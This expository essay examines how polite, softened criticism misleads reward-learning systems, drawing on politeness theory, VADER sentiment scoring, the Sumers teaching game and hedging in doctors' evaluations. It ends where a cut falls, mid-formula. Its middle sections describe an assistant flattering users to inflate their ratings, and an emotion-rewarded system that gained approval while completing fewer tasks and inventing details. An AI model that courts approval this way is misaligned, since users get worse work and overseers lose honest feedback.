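# How Politeness and Face-Saving Distort Rewards Inferred from Human Criticism

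## Face, criticism and learning a reward from words

Reward inference means estimating what a person wants from what they say or do, and expressing that estimate as numbers a system can optimise. AI developers rely on it because nobody can write down in advance a formula for a good essay or a helpful answer, but almost anyone can react to the essays and answers they get. Much of that reaction is criticism, which people often soften to spare the listener's feelings or to protect themselves. A system that takes softened criticism literally will overestimate how much people like its work.

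Suppose a user asks a chat assistant for a speech to mark the retirement of a colleague, Marta. The draft is poor because it could be about anybody, it runs long, and the last paragraph repeats the first. The user would privately give it three out of ten, but she types "not bad, maybe the ending could be a little tighter". Taken literally, those words express mild approval with one small reservation. A system that reads them this way learns that generic speeches are acceptable and that endings should be shorter, so its next draft will probably be the same speech with a shorter last paragraph.

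*Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a man who asks a friend how good his poem was. If she says it wasn't bad, she may think it decent, or she may think it bad and want to be nice. A literal reader, meaning a method that takes the sentiment of the words as the speaker's opinion, allows for only the first explanation. A tact-aware reader allows for both, because it accounts for the speaker's possible wish to be kind or to look kind when inferring her opinion.

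### Face and the threat in criticism

The standard account of why people talk this way begins with face, the public self-image that a person claims and wants others to respect. The sociologist Goffman (1967), in *Interaction Ritual*, defined it as "the positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" through the position others think he has taken in an encounter. Someone who offers to write the retirement speech claims to be good at writing speeches, and a colleague who calls the result dull damages that claim.

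People guard other people's face as well as their own, partly because someone who can calmly watch another person's humiliation looks heartless. Goffman thought that ordinary conversation therefore rests on a "working" acceptance, in which each party goes along with the other's self-presentation and claims to agree with judgments that neither really shares. Anyone who has commented on a friend's novel will know the tactics he listed: omitting awkward facts, giving deliberately ambiguous answers, softening the appraisal slightly, making unflattering remarks as jokes, and explaining beforehand why nobody should take offence.

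He also warned that the tactics do not reveal the motive. A person may protect someone's face out of affection, a belief that the other has a right to it, fear of hostility if they don't, or a wish to keep looking considerate. This matters for reward inference because different motives should respond to different remedies. Anonymity should remove the fear of retaliation, but it gives an affectionate critic no obvious reason to be harsher.

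Brown and Levinson's *Universals in language usage* (1978) turned the idea of face into a theory of wording, based on detailed study of Tamil, Tzeltal (a Mayan language of Mexico) and English. Later writers mostly use their expanded version, *Politeness* (1987). The theory divides face into positive face, the want to be approved of, and negative face, the want to be left unimpeded. A face-threatening act is something said or done that endangers the hearer's or the speaker's face. Criticism threatens the hearer's positive face because it withholds approval. When it also requests changes, as the user's remark about Marta's speech does, it threatens negative face too.

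A speaker with a face-threatening act to perform has five options, which Dimitrova-Galaczi, in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, sets out in order of how much they threaten the hearer. Here they are from most to least threatening, each applied to the complaint that the speech is poor because it could be about anyone:

1. Say it baldly. "This is a poor speech. It could be about anyone. Rewrite it."
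2. Say it with positive politeness, which stresses approval and common ground. "I love the opening joke, you're good at these! Let's get more of Marta into it."
3. Say it with negative politeness, which stresses the hearer's freedom to refuse. "Sorry to be a nuisance, but could you perhaps make it slightly more specific to Marta?"
4. Hint. "Marta did spend thirty-one years here, you know."
5. Say nothing about it. "Thanks!" (The user then writes the speech herself.)

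The theory calls the first three "on record" and a hint "off record". According to *Face Threatening Acts* (2009), a University of Southampton summary for students, the difference is whether the listener can hold the speaker to a particular intent. The user who mentions Marta's thirty-one years can always say that she was only reminiscing.

Real remarks mix the options. A user who says "not bad, maybe the ending could be a little tighter" gives some approval with "not bad" and leaves the hearer room to decline with "maybe" and "a little". The user never mentions the main complaint, that the speech has nothing of Marta in it, and so takes the fifth option on that point while appearing to give feedback.

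The sentiment of the five wordings does not follow their order of threat. The bald version is plainly negative, but the second, which the theory counts as the next most threatening, is probably the most cheerful, and the hint is close to neutral. A developer therefore could not recover the opinion by assuming that nicer wording reflects more tact.

### Who should soften most

Brown and Levinson proposed that speakers choose among the options according to the weight of the threat, which they wrote as a sum:

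$$W = D(S,H) + P(H,S) + R$$

$D$ is the social distance between speaker $S$ and hearer $H$. $P$ is the hearer's power over the speaker, so a director's power over an intern adds weight when the intern criticises the director, but not when the director criticises the intern. $R$ is how serious an imposition the speaker's culture considers the act to be. The speaker moves further down the list as the total weight increases, until at some weight she says nothing.

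So people should soften criticism more for strangers than for friends, more for those who can reward or punish them, and more when the criticism is serious. Goffman had already relayed a cynical civil servant's account of how rank determines whose feelings count in a British ministry. In his account, nobody need consider a junior clerk's feelings if the public interest requires the clerk's removal. An Assistant Secretary's feelings deserve careful thought, within reason, and a Permanent Secretary's are a principal element in the situation.

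The effect of distance is less simple than the formula suggests. Goffman observed that losing face matters less between people who will never meet again, because it can't affect their future dealings. He was writing about a person's own face, but if the point extends to criticism, a one-off anonymous reviewer might be blunter than a colleague, even though the reviewer is more distant.

The sum has two consequences for reward inference, though Brown and Levinson reported neither as a finding. First, the same degree of softening can have different causes. An intern who hedges heavily about a director's speech may dislike it only moderately, since the director's power already accounts for much of the weight. The same hedging between old friends of equal rank suggests a severe opinion, because little else would explain it. A reader who knows nothing about the relationship cannot tell these cases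 apart. Second, if worse opinions make graver criticisms and so raise $R$, which seems likely, softening will be greatest for the worst work, where accurate criticism is most important for a learning system.

The evidence for this last term is shaky. Song (2017), in *The Brown and Levinson theory revisited*, tested the formula statistically with people of American, East Asian and Latin American backgrounds and found that the size of the task imposed had no significant effect on how speakers determined politeness. A burdensome task differs from a wounding opinion, so the result does not settle how people handle criticism. Still, it is a reason to use the formula as a list of factors to measure rather than as a way to calculate politeness. Scholars of Japanese and Chinese, among others, also dispute that the theory holds everywhere.

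It is also unclear who the hearer is when someone criticizes a machine. A chatbot has no obvious power over its user. But a paid worker who scores a company's model may be thinking of the company, which can stop sending work, and an ordinary user may picture the engineers who will read the log. The theory predicts a different amount of tact in each case, and it does not address whether a program has face to lose.

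### From feedback to a reward

A reward, in machine learning, is a number that a system learns to make as large as possible. A reward function assigns such a number to each outcome. In the simplest version the number is a weighted sum of features of the outcome:

$$r(x) = w_1 f_1(x) + w_2 f_2(x) + \dots + w_n f_n(x)$$

For a speech $x$, one feature might measure how specific it is to Marta and another how long its ending is. The weights describe what the user cares about, and reward inference estimates them from her feedback. Every method assumes something, explicitly or implicitly, about how opinions turn into feedback, and politeness can distort the estimates by making that assumption wrong.

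In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) let human teachers give an artificial learner feedback in free text, where most earlier work had expected a fixed form such as commands. Their method identifies which features of the task a comment concerns and how positive or negative the comment is about each, then regresses the sentiment on the features to estimate the teacher's reward function. They call this an analogue of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers someone's reward from their actions. They built two learners based on sentiment and a third that was a neural network trained end to end, and all three learned successfully from live human teachers.

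That is good evidence for the link between words and a learned reward. It does not cover the link between private opinion and words, and no study appears to have followed opinions through both. Applied to the retirement speech, a method of this kind would find weak approval of the whole draft, weak disapproval of the ending, and no complaint about the omission of Marta. The estimate would be wrong in size, because the approval is false, and wrong in target, because the only fault mentioned is minor. Silent users are even harder to account for, since they leave no text to reinterpret. If unhappy people stay quiet more often than happy ones, the remaining comments will make the system look better than it is.

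Ratings replace the comment with a number, such as four stars out of five. A rater (anyone whose judgement serves as a learning signal, paid or not) can add a star out of kindness as easily as a kind adjective, even though a number looks cleaner than prose because it contains no hedges. Some raters also give four stars to nearly everything. This habit in using the scale is called a response style, and it may not involve tact.

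With comparisons, the rater sees two outputs and picks the better one. Developers commonly fit such choices with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing $A$ over $B$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Politeness should distort comparisons less easily than ratings. If a kind rater inflates both outputs by the same amount, the inflation cancels out of the difference. Choosing also insults nobody, since one of the two has to lose. But if the form offers "about the same" or "slightly better", a kind rater can use those answers to soften the loss, which shrinks the estimated gap. Raters are presumably more tempted to do this when they think a colleague wrote one of the two. One drawback of comparisons is that a choice between two bad speeches does not reveal that both are bad.

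Behaviour here means whether people keep the output, edit it, ask again or give up. A user who deletes a draft and starts over shows her opinion without putting it into words, and she has little reason to be tactful because she is not addressing anyone. But people can also act out of politeness. Goffman noted that street salesmen can put on a performance that will collapse unless the customer buys, so a reluctant customer buys to save the salesman's face. A system that inferred from the purchase that the customer liked the goods would make the same mistake as a reader who takes polite words literally.

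### Uncertainty, flattery and mistakes

Softening is a gap between what a person privately thinks and what she lets others see. Feedback can also be vague or too favourable when she is saying just what she thinks, and correcting for tact will then make the inferred reward less accurate.

Sincere uncertainty is the easiest thing to confuse with face-saving, because the wording can be identical. Wilamová (2005), in *On the Function of Hedging Devices in Negatively Polite Discourse*, describes how speakers use hedges, words or phrases that weaken a claim, to soften refusals, disagreement and criticism. But a person may also write "maybe the ending could be tighter" because she does not know whether a tighter ending would help. Her "maybe" is then part of her opinion, and a reward learner should learn little from the remark instead of assuming a harsh verdict behind it. If asked in confidence,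 a tactful user would become blunter, while an uncertain one would still say "maybe".

Flattery can also go from the system to the user, which AI researchers usually call sycophancy. The assistant praises the user's instructions or agrees with her views, and she comes to think better of the draft than she otherwise would. If she then gives it seven out of ten, the rating is her sincere opinion, but the flattery has inflated that opinion. Asking her in private would not lower the rating, though showing her the same draft without the compliments might.

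Raters also make mistakes. Suppose the speech gets Marta's job title wrong and the user, who joined the firm last spring, does not notice. She rates it nine and would give anyone the same score. A rater who knows Marta would be needed to catch the error. A tact-aware reader that lowered the nine to a seven might, by luck, be closer to the real quality of the speech, but it would be further from what the user thinks.

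## How a literal reader turns softened criticism into approval

A literal reader has to turn a sentence into a number and work out what the number applies to. Sumers and colleagues built a literal reader simple enough to follow by hand, which makes it easy to see how kind wording becomes a high reward.

### The teaching game

The team recruited 208 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and put them in pairs. In each pair, the learner steered a robot around a screen to collect coloured shapes while the teacher watched. Every object was worth between −10 and 10 points, but only the teacher could see the values. Colour decided whether an object gained or lost points and shape decided how many, so one teacher might want pink squares most. Each level had five objects in each of four corners, and the learner had eight seconds, enough to reach one corner. The teacher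 then typed whatever feedback she liked. Each pair played ten levels, and a bonus of up to a dollar depended on the learner's score.

The researchers assigned the point values, so they knew what each teacher wanted and could check any estimate against it. The game also gave teachers little reason to be tactful, because they earned more if the stranger they were teaching understood them. Someone commenting on a colleague's speech has more to lose by being blunt, so the results describe a literal reader under favourable conditions.

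### From a sentence to a weight

The "literal" learner works in five steps.

1. It splits each message at punctuation marks and treats each piece as a separate remark.
2. It classifies the remark, using categories it learned from 685 examples that the team had labelled. Evaluative feedback judges what the learner just did ("Good job"). Imperative feedback names something the learner should have done ("Top left would have been better"). Descriptive feedback concerns a kind of object ("I think Yellow is bad").
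3. It finds the features the remark is about. For evaluative feedback, these belong to the objects the learner just collected. For imperative feedback, they belong to the objects in the corner the teacher named. For descriptive feedback, they are whatever features the words mention. The result is a list of numbers, $\mathbf{f}$, that add up to one. If the learner collected three pink squares and one blue circle and the teacher typed "Good job", $\mathbf{f}$ has 0.75 for pink squares, 0.25 for blue circles and zero for everything else.
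4. It scores the sentiment of the remark with VADER, a free program that rates text from −1 to 1, and multiplies the score by 30.
5. It updates its estimate of the teacher's weights, $\mathbf{w}$, by Bayesian linear regression, which starts from a guess and moves it towards each new observation.

The last step rests on an assumption about where sentiment comes from:

$$\zeta \sim \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{f}^\top \mathbf{w},\ \sigma^2)$$

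Here $\zeta$ is the sentiment score after multiplication. The formula sets it equal to the average worth of the features under discussion, plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The noise is as likely to make a remark too harsh as too kind, so the model does not allow for a teacher who consistently sounds kinder than she feels.

The learner begins by guessing that every weight is zero, with a variance of 25, which puts about 95% of the probability between −10 and 10. The noise variance is 0.5. After one remark about a single feature, the estimated weight is

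$$\mu = \frac{25}{25 + 0.5}\,\zeta \approx 0.98\,\zeta$$

so the learner adopts 98% of the first score it gets. The variance for that weight drops from 25 to about 0.49, a standard deviation of only 0.7 points. Sumers and colleagues chose the noise level and the multiplier of 30 by grid search, which means trying many values and keeping the best. In a game where teachers wanted to be understood, it apparently paid to treat tone as a nearly exact measurement.

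### The arithmetic of "not horrible"

VADER's scores start from a list of rated words. Hutto and Gilbert (*VADER*, 2014) had ten people rate each of more than 9,000 words, emoticons and slang terms out of context, from −4 to 4, and kept about 7,500 on which the raters roughly agreed. "Great" has a value of 3.1, "good" 1.9, "okay" 0.9 and "horrible" −2.5.

A few rules then adjust these values. Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, give them in the version for NLTK, a widely used Python library for working with text. A negation such as "not" or "wasn't" multiplies a word's value by −0.74. A weakener such as "slightly" or "kind of" moves the value up to 0.293 closer to zero. The program adds up the adjusted values to get a total $s$, and squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1:

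$$\text{score} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + 15}}$$

For "wasn't horrible", $s$ is −2.5 × −0.74, or 1.85. That gives a score of 0.431, or 12.9 after multiplying by 30. "Good" comes to 13.2. NLTK's *Sample usage for sentiment* lists the same scores before multiplication, with 0.431 for "At least it isn't a horrible book" and 0.4404 for "The book was good". The table applies the same rules to other ways a person might describe a draft.

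| Wording | Total after the rules | VADER score | Score × 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 3.10 | 0.62 | 18.7 |
| good | 1.90 | 0.44 | 13.2 |
| not horrible | 1.85 | 0.43 | 12.9 |
| kind of good | 1.61 | 0.38 | 11.5 |
| okay | 0.90 | 0.23 | 6.8 |
| not okay | −0.67 | −0.17 | −5.1 |
| not good | −1.41 | −0.34 | −10.2 |
| not great | −2.29 | −0.51 | −15.3 |
| horrible | −2.50 | −0.54 | −16.3 |

VADER scores "not horrible" almost twice as high as "okay" because negation reverses a word's value and keeps most of its size. The stronger the insult a speaker denies, the more positive the score. The same rule puts "not great" below "not good" and "not good" below "not okay", which is probably the reverse of how most English speakers would rank them. People who call a draft "not horrible" are usually ruling out the bottom of the scale, and the score doesn't account for the social goals that lead them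 to choose that phrase over "okay".

Hedges distort a literal reader's score less than denials do. VADER's list of weakeners includes "slightly", "somewhat" and "little" but has no entry for "maybe", "perhaps" or "a bit". In the game, "I think Yellow is bad" scored −16, the same as a flat statement would. A literal reader therefore still picks up most of the criticism when a critic hedges but uses a negative word.

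Suppose yellow squares are worth −8 and the teacher types the denial "the yellow squares weren't horrible". From the score of 12.9, the regression sets their weight to about 12.7, which is more than the best object in the game was worth. The estimate is almost 21 points too high, and its standard deviation of 0.7 implies almost no uncertainty. If she later types "the yellow squares were horrible", the two remarks nearly cancel and the weight falls to about −1.7. After two polite remarks and one blunt one, the weight is still positive, at about 3.2.

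The learner also misreads the user from the retirement speech example, who said "not bad, maybe the ending could be a little tighter". It splits her remark at the comma and applies the first half to the whole draft. "Not bad" scores 12.9 because "bad" has the same value as "horrible", and PyPI's *VADER-Sentiment-Analysis*, a page for one copy of the program, lists the matching 0.431 for "Not bad at all". The second half probably contains no word with a value of its own, so it scores zero, and her only stated complaint does not count against the ending. A draft she would privately give three out of ten therefore earns nearly the same credit as a good one.

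VADER has a rule that catches one common form of softening, praise followed by criticism. When a sentence contains "but", VADER halves the value of every word before it and multiplies the value of every word after it by 1.5. "The opening was good but the rest was horrible" therefore scores −17.6 after multiplication by 30, slightly worse than "horrible" alone. But the rule only catches criticism that contains a negative word. NLTK's examples include a joke about a shoddy product, split into three pieces. "They fall in love with the product" scores 0.6369, while "but then it breaks" and "usually around the time the 90 day warranty expires" both score zero. Multiplied by 30, the three scores total 19.1, so the complaint is counted as praise.

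A newer program would avoid some of these VADER errors. Better software cannot remove the rest, because accuracy in sentiment analysis means agreement with people's judgements of the text. Hutto and Gilbert tested VADER against the average of 20 people's ratings of how positive or negative each tweet was. Its scores correlated with that average at 0.881, about as well as a single person's did (0.888). Nobody asked the writers what they privately thought. A program that matched the ratings perfectly would still score a kind remark about a bad speech as positive.

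### Neutral words as praise

Sumers and colleagues also built a "pragmatic" learner, named after pragmatics, the study of what speakers convey beyond the literal meaning of their words. It adds two rules to the literal learner, neither of which corrects for tact. The program scores a remark with neutral sentiment as +15, and after each remark it makes a second update that lowers the weights of all the features the teacher did not mention.

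Both rules suited the game, because teachers often typed just "pink circles" or "top left" to mean that these were good, and they tended to mention what mattered. To test the learners, the team recruited another 148 people through Prolific, a similar recruitment service, and paired each with one artificial learner. Averaged over ten levels, the literal learner earned 34.7% of the highest possible points, the pragmatic one 42.8% and the human learners from the earlier games 44.3%. The team estimated the gap between the pragmatic and literal learners at 7.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 12.9. The human learners had a small advantage because they could see their running score, which the programs were not given.

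The same rules would make softened criticism harder to interpret. A tactful critic often describes a fault in neutral words and lets the listener draw the conclusion. The pragmatic learner would score "but then it breaks" at +15, higher than "good". It would also treat the suggestion that Marta's ending could be tighter as strong praise for the ending. Because the user didn't state her main complaint, the second rule would lower the weight on being specific to Marta, a weight the literal learner would leave unchanged.

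The gain from 34.7 to 42.8 shows that assumptions about how people talk can help a lot when they suit the setting. It is not evidence that the method can identify criticism that has been softened to be polite.

For a third learner, the team trained a neural network to predict the teacher's actual weights from her words and from what the learner had just done. Because its target was the true weights rather than the tone, it could in principle learn that certain kind phrases go with bad results. It scored 35.0 with live teachers, about the same as the literal learner. It had only 388 rounds of play to learn from, and it mishandled negative remarks about particular features, which were rare in the data. The team also had to discard many successful rounds before training, because otherwise the network would have learned to predict good results by default. Such training is harder outside a game,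 because someone must already know what the critics really want.

### What the distortion does to the weights

The harm softening does depends on its pattern. Three patterns call for different corrections. All three follow from the regression and are not experimental findings.

Suppose first that a teacher always sounds $b$ points happier than she is. Six points would be a modest amount, as it is the distance between "bad" at −16.3 and "not good" at −10.2. Her scores then follow

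$$\zeta = \mathbf{f}^\top\mathbf{w} + b = \mathbf{f}^\top(\mathbf{w} + b\mathbf{1})$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. The two sides are equal because the entries of $\mathbf{f}$ add up to one, so raising every weight by $b$ raises their average by exactly $b$. Given enough remarks about every feature, the regression settles on weights that are all $b$ too high.

Adding $b$ to every weight preserves the order of the weights and the order of any two options of equal size, since two sets of five objects both gain $5b$. But it shifts the zero point. When $b$ is 6, a feature worth −4 looks worth +2, so the learner collects objects it should leave alone. Options of different sizes can also change places. Suppose one corner has one object worth 8 and four worth −10, and another has five objects worth −1 each. The best choice is to take only the 8. With six points added to each object, the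 8 looks like 14 and each −1 looks like 5, so the second corner appears to offer 25 points. The learner goes there and loses five. A system that wrote speeches this way would pad them, because every dull extra paragraph would seem to add a little value.

An intercept, the extra regression term statisticians usually add to absorb a constant shift, would not work here. When feature lists always add up to one, a kind teacher produces the same scores as a blunt teacher whose weights are all $b$ higher, so no number of remarks can distinguish the two. Estimating the size of the shift requires other information, such as an item whose worth to the teacher is already known.

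A constant shift is the mildest case. People may soften more as their opinion gets worse, as the formula for face-threatening acts suggested. Suppose a critic expresses praise in full but removes three-quarters of the severity from any complaint. Opinions of −8, −4 and +4 are then expressed as −2, −1 and +4. This compresses the bottom of the scale, and subtracting a constant cannot undo the compression. Faults also get too little weight relative to merits. If being generic lowers a speech's value by 8 points and a good joke raises it by 3, a generic speech with a good joke is worth −5, but the learned total is +1.

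If the softening grows faster than the severity, the worst work can score higher than mediocre work. For example, if a critic calls a mediocre draft "not good" and a bad one "not horrible," VADER scores the bad draft 23 points higher.

Someone who knew how strongly each opinion was compressed could reverse the process, but this would also amplify the noise. If complaints were shrunk to a quarter of their size, multiplying them by four would restore them but also multiply the noise in them by four. And if everything below a certain quality is called "not bad", no formula can recover the differences, because the words are the same.

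The remaining pattern comes from pooling people who soften by different amounts. Suppose that all raters want the same things and that each remark concerns one feature. The weight that the regression learns for feature $j$ is then approximately

$$\hat{w}_j \approx w_j + \bar{b}_j$$

where $\bar{b}_j$ is the average shift among the people who commented on that feature. If a blunt rater comments on feature A, worth 2, and a rater who adds eight points comments on feature B, worth −3, the learned weights are 2 and 5. The order has reversed. More remarks from the same two people would reduce the random noise but leave the reversal in place.

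Pooling did not cause this harm in the teaching game. When Sumers and colleagues trained their learners on remarks drawn at random from the whole collection, all of the learners did better than with a single teacher. The neural network improved most, which the team took as a sign that it was vulnerable to individual teachers' quirks. Pooling was probably safe because the random drawing kept any feature from ending up mainly with tactful teachers. In ordinary use, remarks aren't distributed at random. If interns mostly comment on the director's speeches and the director mostly comments on theirs, the system will learn that directors write better speeches.

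### Hints attached to the wrong action

So far the learner has always known what a remark was about. Hints make the subject harder to identify, because people often hint at a fault by talking about something else. "Top left would have been better" contains no negative word, and its sentiment score in the game was +17. The criticism lies entirely in the comparison with what the learner did.

Suppose the learner went to the bottom right and collected yellow circles, while pink squares sat in the top left. If the program correctly classifies the teacher's remark as imperative, it applies the +17 to the pink squares and raises their weight to about 16.7. If it misclassifies the remark as evaluative, it applies the +17 to whatever the learner just collected. This raises the weight on yellow circles to 16.7 instead, so the program treats the teacher's complaint as strong praise for the mistake.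 On the next level, the learner will look for more yellow circles.

Even in the correct reading, the program loses some of what the teacher said. Comparing the two corners gives information about both, but the program only adds points to the features of the top left and takes none from those of the bottom right. It also treats "better" as a measure of how good the top left is on its own, although a teacher could say the same if the top left were worth −2 and the bottom right −9.

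These mistakes had limited scope in the game. Imperative feedback appeared in only 6% of rounds, against 63% for evaluative and 34% for descriptive. It also always named a corner, so the team could find the target by searching for a few set phrases. The classifier's overall accuracy score was 0.86 out of 1, which doesn't show how often it mistook an imperative remark for a verdict. Conversation about writing can refer to far more things. "The version you did for Paul was lovely" praises another speech and possibly criticizes this one. "Marta did spend thirty-one years here, you know" names no part of the draft. The literal learner would probably score it as zero and ignore it, while the pragmatic learner would assign 15 points to someone.

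### Literal scoring in later systems

Developers still reward systems for surface signs of approval, even though language models trained on chat logs can detect far more in a remark than a word list like VADER, which is more than a decade old.

*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes VARS, which helps a chat assistant remember what each user likes. A small model extracts preferences from the conversation, such as wanting to see each step of an algebra problem, and stores them. VARS also keeps a numerical profile of each user that influences which stored preferences the assistant receives. After each exchange, it adjusts the profile according to a reward based on keywords in the user's next message. Words like "incorrect" and "redo" count as −1, and words like "thanks" and "continue" count for up to +1. If the next message changes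 the subject, VARS shrinks the reward because the reaction is harder to interpret.

A user who types "Thanks!" and then writes Marta's speech herself would therefore give VARS a positive reward. VARS limits the damage by subtracting a running average of the user's past rewards before it updates her profile. Hao and colleagues included this step to make learning steadier, which is standard practice, but it should also remove much of any constant shift in the rewards. If a user thanks the assistant every time, her average rises towards her usual reward, and further thanks have less effect. At the published setting, the average takes about 14 messages to get halfway there. Subtracting the average offers no protection when a user is most polite about the worst answers.

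Hao and colleagues tested VARS on mathematics and programming tasks with 60 users simulated by a language model, each over 60 sessions. VARS completed 55.2% of tasks, statistically indistinguishable from the 54.4% completed by an assistant that wrote itself a summary after each session. VARS ran out of turns less often (26.4% of sessions against 28.8%) and required less typing from the user. The test did not involve politeness, and the team acknowledges that keywords may miss subtle feedback and that simulated users can be unrealistically patient. When they deleted half of the negative keywords, the learned profiles did not change, perhaps because the simulated users complained in a few stock words. Real people trying to save the listener's face may avoid those words.

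*All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses emotion in place of keywords. Its system, LUSTER, helps people with tasks such as finding and booking a place that meets their requirements. During training, a simulated user answers each response and labels its own emotion, which counts as +1 if positive, 0 if neutral and −1 if negative. LUSTER generates several responses at the same point in a conversation and rewards each according to how it compares with the others. This cancels any constant cheerfulness in the user. But LUSTER discards the comparison if every response gets the same label, so it would learn nothing from a user polite enough to seem satisfied with everything.

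The team also tried training with the emotion reward alone. Compared with a version that did not use emotion, average user sentiment rose from 0.327 to 0.404, but the share of completed tasks fell from 54.4% to 49.0%, and responses left out or invented details more often. With a weaker underlying language model, however, task completion rose from 47.2% to 49.8%.

Feng and colleagues did not test politeness either, and their simulated users had no separate private opinion to compare with the emotion they displayed. Still, they measured a fall in completed tasks as the system gained approval it hadn't earned, and a literal reader of tactful people would also reward unearned approval. Adding a second reward for completing the task solved the problem in LUSTER, raising completion to 58.0% while sentiment stayed above its starting point, at 0.352. This remedy requires a result the system can check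 without asking anyone's opinion. It can check whether a booking meets the user's requirements, but the quality of a retirement speech depends largely on what people think of it.

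## What softened criticism looks like and how well people decode it

A friend who heard "not bad, maybe the ending could be a little tighter" would probably guess that the user disliked the speech, because the praise is thin and the user said nothing about Marta. A tact-aware reader has to imitate guesses like this, so it helps to know which signs people use and how often they guess right.

### Ways to soften a criticism

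The table applies eight common devices to the retirement speech. The scores follow VADER's rules, on its own scale from −1 to 1.

| Device | Example | Literal score | What reveals the criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | "I think the ending is bad." | −0.54 | The negative word is still there |
| Weakening adverb | "The ending is kind of bad." | −0.50 | The adverb shrinks the fault but admits it |
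| Negated adjective | "The opening wasn't bad." | +0.43 | The critic denies a charge nobody made |
| Praise before criticism | "Great opening, but it could be about anyone." | +0.37 | The part after "but" is more specific |
| Advice or a question | "Could you add a story from her first year?" | about 0 | The draft lacks what the critic asks for |
| Impersonal wording | "Her years in the Leeds office are not mentioned." | about 0 | The critic reports a gap and blames nobody |
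| Faint praise | "It's a good speech." | +0.44 | This critic uses stronger words for work she likes |
| Omission | "Great opening." | +0.62 | The critic skips what matters most |

The literal reader does well only with the first two. It scores everything else as neutral or positive, and gives the highest score to the critic who leaves out the most. Recognizing faint praise and omission also requires knowledge from outside the remark. For example, "It's a good speech" is faint praise from someone who calls most things brilliant, but high praise from someone who rarely goes beyond "fine".

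People use these devices heavily even when criticism is their job. Boginskaya (2025), in *Why Don’t You…*, studied 192 first-round reviews of scientific papers and counted 2,756 markers of negative politeness, about one every 50 words. Suggestions made up 36% of them and hedges 28%. Most of the rest either presented the criticism as the reviewer's personal view ("in my opinion") or avoided mentioning the author ("it is not clear"). Less than 1% were apologies.

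One reviewer wrote that the order of presentation "could be improved". A word list that counts "improved" as positive would score this complaint as praise. Reviewers also generally expect authors to comply with such requests, even when polite wording makes them sound optional.

Boginskaya checked each marker in context, but she had no access to the reviewers' private opinions. A reviewer who writes "if I'm not mistaken" may be softening a correction or may actually be unsure. The sample includes only papers that the journals eventually published, so it leaves out those that reviewers caused to be permanently rejected. These journals also publish their reviews, which may encourage tact. Boginskaya cites an older study in which Kourilova found that direct criticism was common and attributed it to the reviewers' anonymity.

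### Coded reports on trainee doctors

Hospital evaluations are better evidence, because supervising doctors give each trainee scores as well as a comment. *Hedging to save face* (Ginsburg, van der Vleuten and colleagues, 2015) studied reports on first-year internal medicine residents (doctors training in a specialty) at the University of Toronto. The year's 63 residents each completed about nine rotations, and a supervising physician filled in a report after each one. The team coded 637 comment boxes line by line using Brown and Levinson's list of politeness strategies, and compared comments on the highest-rated and lowest-rated residents.

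They found so much hedging that they divided it further. With a plausibility shield, the writer limits the claim or signals doubt, as in "during my brief encounters with the resident". With an attribution shield, the writer assigns the opinion to other people or to nobody, as in "no weaknesses were identified". The team also counted code words, ordinary phrases that doctors conventionally use to mean something worse. The classic example is "good", which doctors understand as "below average". "Solid" and "met expectations" are used similarly.

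The first two columns of figures below give the share of comments that contained each device. The last two use Bayes' rule to reverse the question and ask how likely a comment with that device is to concern a low-rated resident:

$$P(\text{low} \mid \text{device}) = \frac{pL}{pL + (1-p)H}$$

$L$ and $H$ are the shares for low-rated and high-rated residents, and $p$ is the proportion of all comments about low-rated residents. Ginsburg and colleagues did not make this calculation.

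| Device | Low-rated | High-rated | Chance of low-rated if $p$ = 50% | Chance of low-rated if $p$ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any hedge | 94% | 71% | 57% | 13% |
| Plausibility shield | 67% | 44% | 60% | 14% |
| Attribution shield | 39% | 23% | 63% | 16% |
| Code words such as "good" | 41% | 15% | 73% | 23% |
| Compliments ("a real pleasure to work with") | 27% | 53% | 34% | 5% |
| Emphatic praise ("absolutely outstanding") | 2% | about 33% | 6% | 1% |

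A hedge is very weak evidence of disapproval. If one comment in ten is about a low-rated resident, finding a hedge in a comment raises the chance that it is about such a resident from 10% to only 13%. A program that marked residents down for every hedged comment would mostly penalize residents who were not rated low. Code words are more informative, but at the same base rate, more than three-quarters of the comments containing them would still be about residents who were not rated low.

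Emphatic praise is the clearest signal. Supervisors almost never gave it to low-rated residents, so a comment that contains it can probably be taken literally. Its absence proves little, because about two-thirds of the comments on high-rated residents lacked it too. The comparison also left out residents with middling ratings, and including them would probably make every signal less decisive.

Supervisors may hedge even about an excellent doctor because, as Ginsburg and colleagues point out, they write for several readers, including programme directors and appeals committees, and another supervisor may see the same resident differently. A writer who praises an "excellent knowledge base for his level of training" is partly protected if the resident later struggles. Some hedging may also be habit, since only 12 comment boxes consisted entirely of plain statements. The comments were anonymous,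 so the team could not ask the writers what they had meant.

### How well insiders read the code

In *Reading between the lines*, the same research group (Ginsburg, Regehr and colleagues, 2015) gave each of 24 supervising physicians a year's comments on 15 or 16 residents, without the scores. The physicians sorted the residents into four categories, from outstanding to unsafe, ranked them within each category, and then explained their choices in interviews.

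All of the readers described reading between the lines. They scanned for "red flags", a term they used for good signs as well as bad. "Good" and "solid" suggested a problem, while "exemplary" and "chief resident material" suggested a star. Readers also became suspicious when supervisors praised how hard a resident worked but never mentioned medical knowledge. They trusted specific comments more than ones that could describe anybody. They took a long comment as a sign that the writer knew the resident, but not as a sign of how good the resident was.

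Ginsburg, van der Vleuten and Eva (2017), in *The Hidden Value of Narrative Comments for Assessment*, measured agreement by having four physicians from outside the programme rank the residents in each of two year groups. Reliability is the share of the variation in rankings that comes from differences between residents rather than from disagreement between readers. For one physician reading a full year of comments, it was 0.60 in one year group and 0.73 in the other. Two such physicians' rankings would correlate at about those levels, so they would agree broadly but differ about many individuals.

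Averaging several readers cancels some of their private quirks. If one reader has reliability $r$, the average of $k$ readers should have

$$R_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

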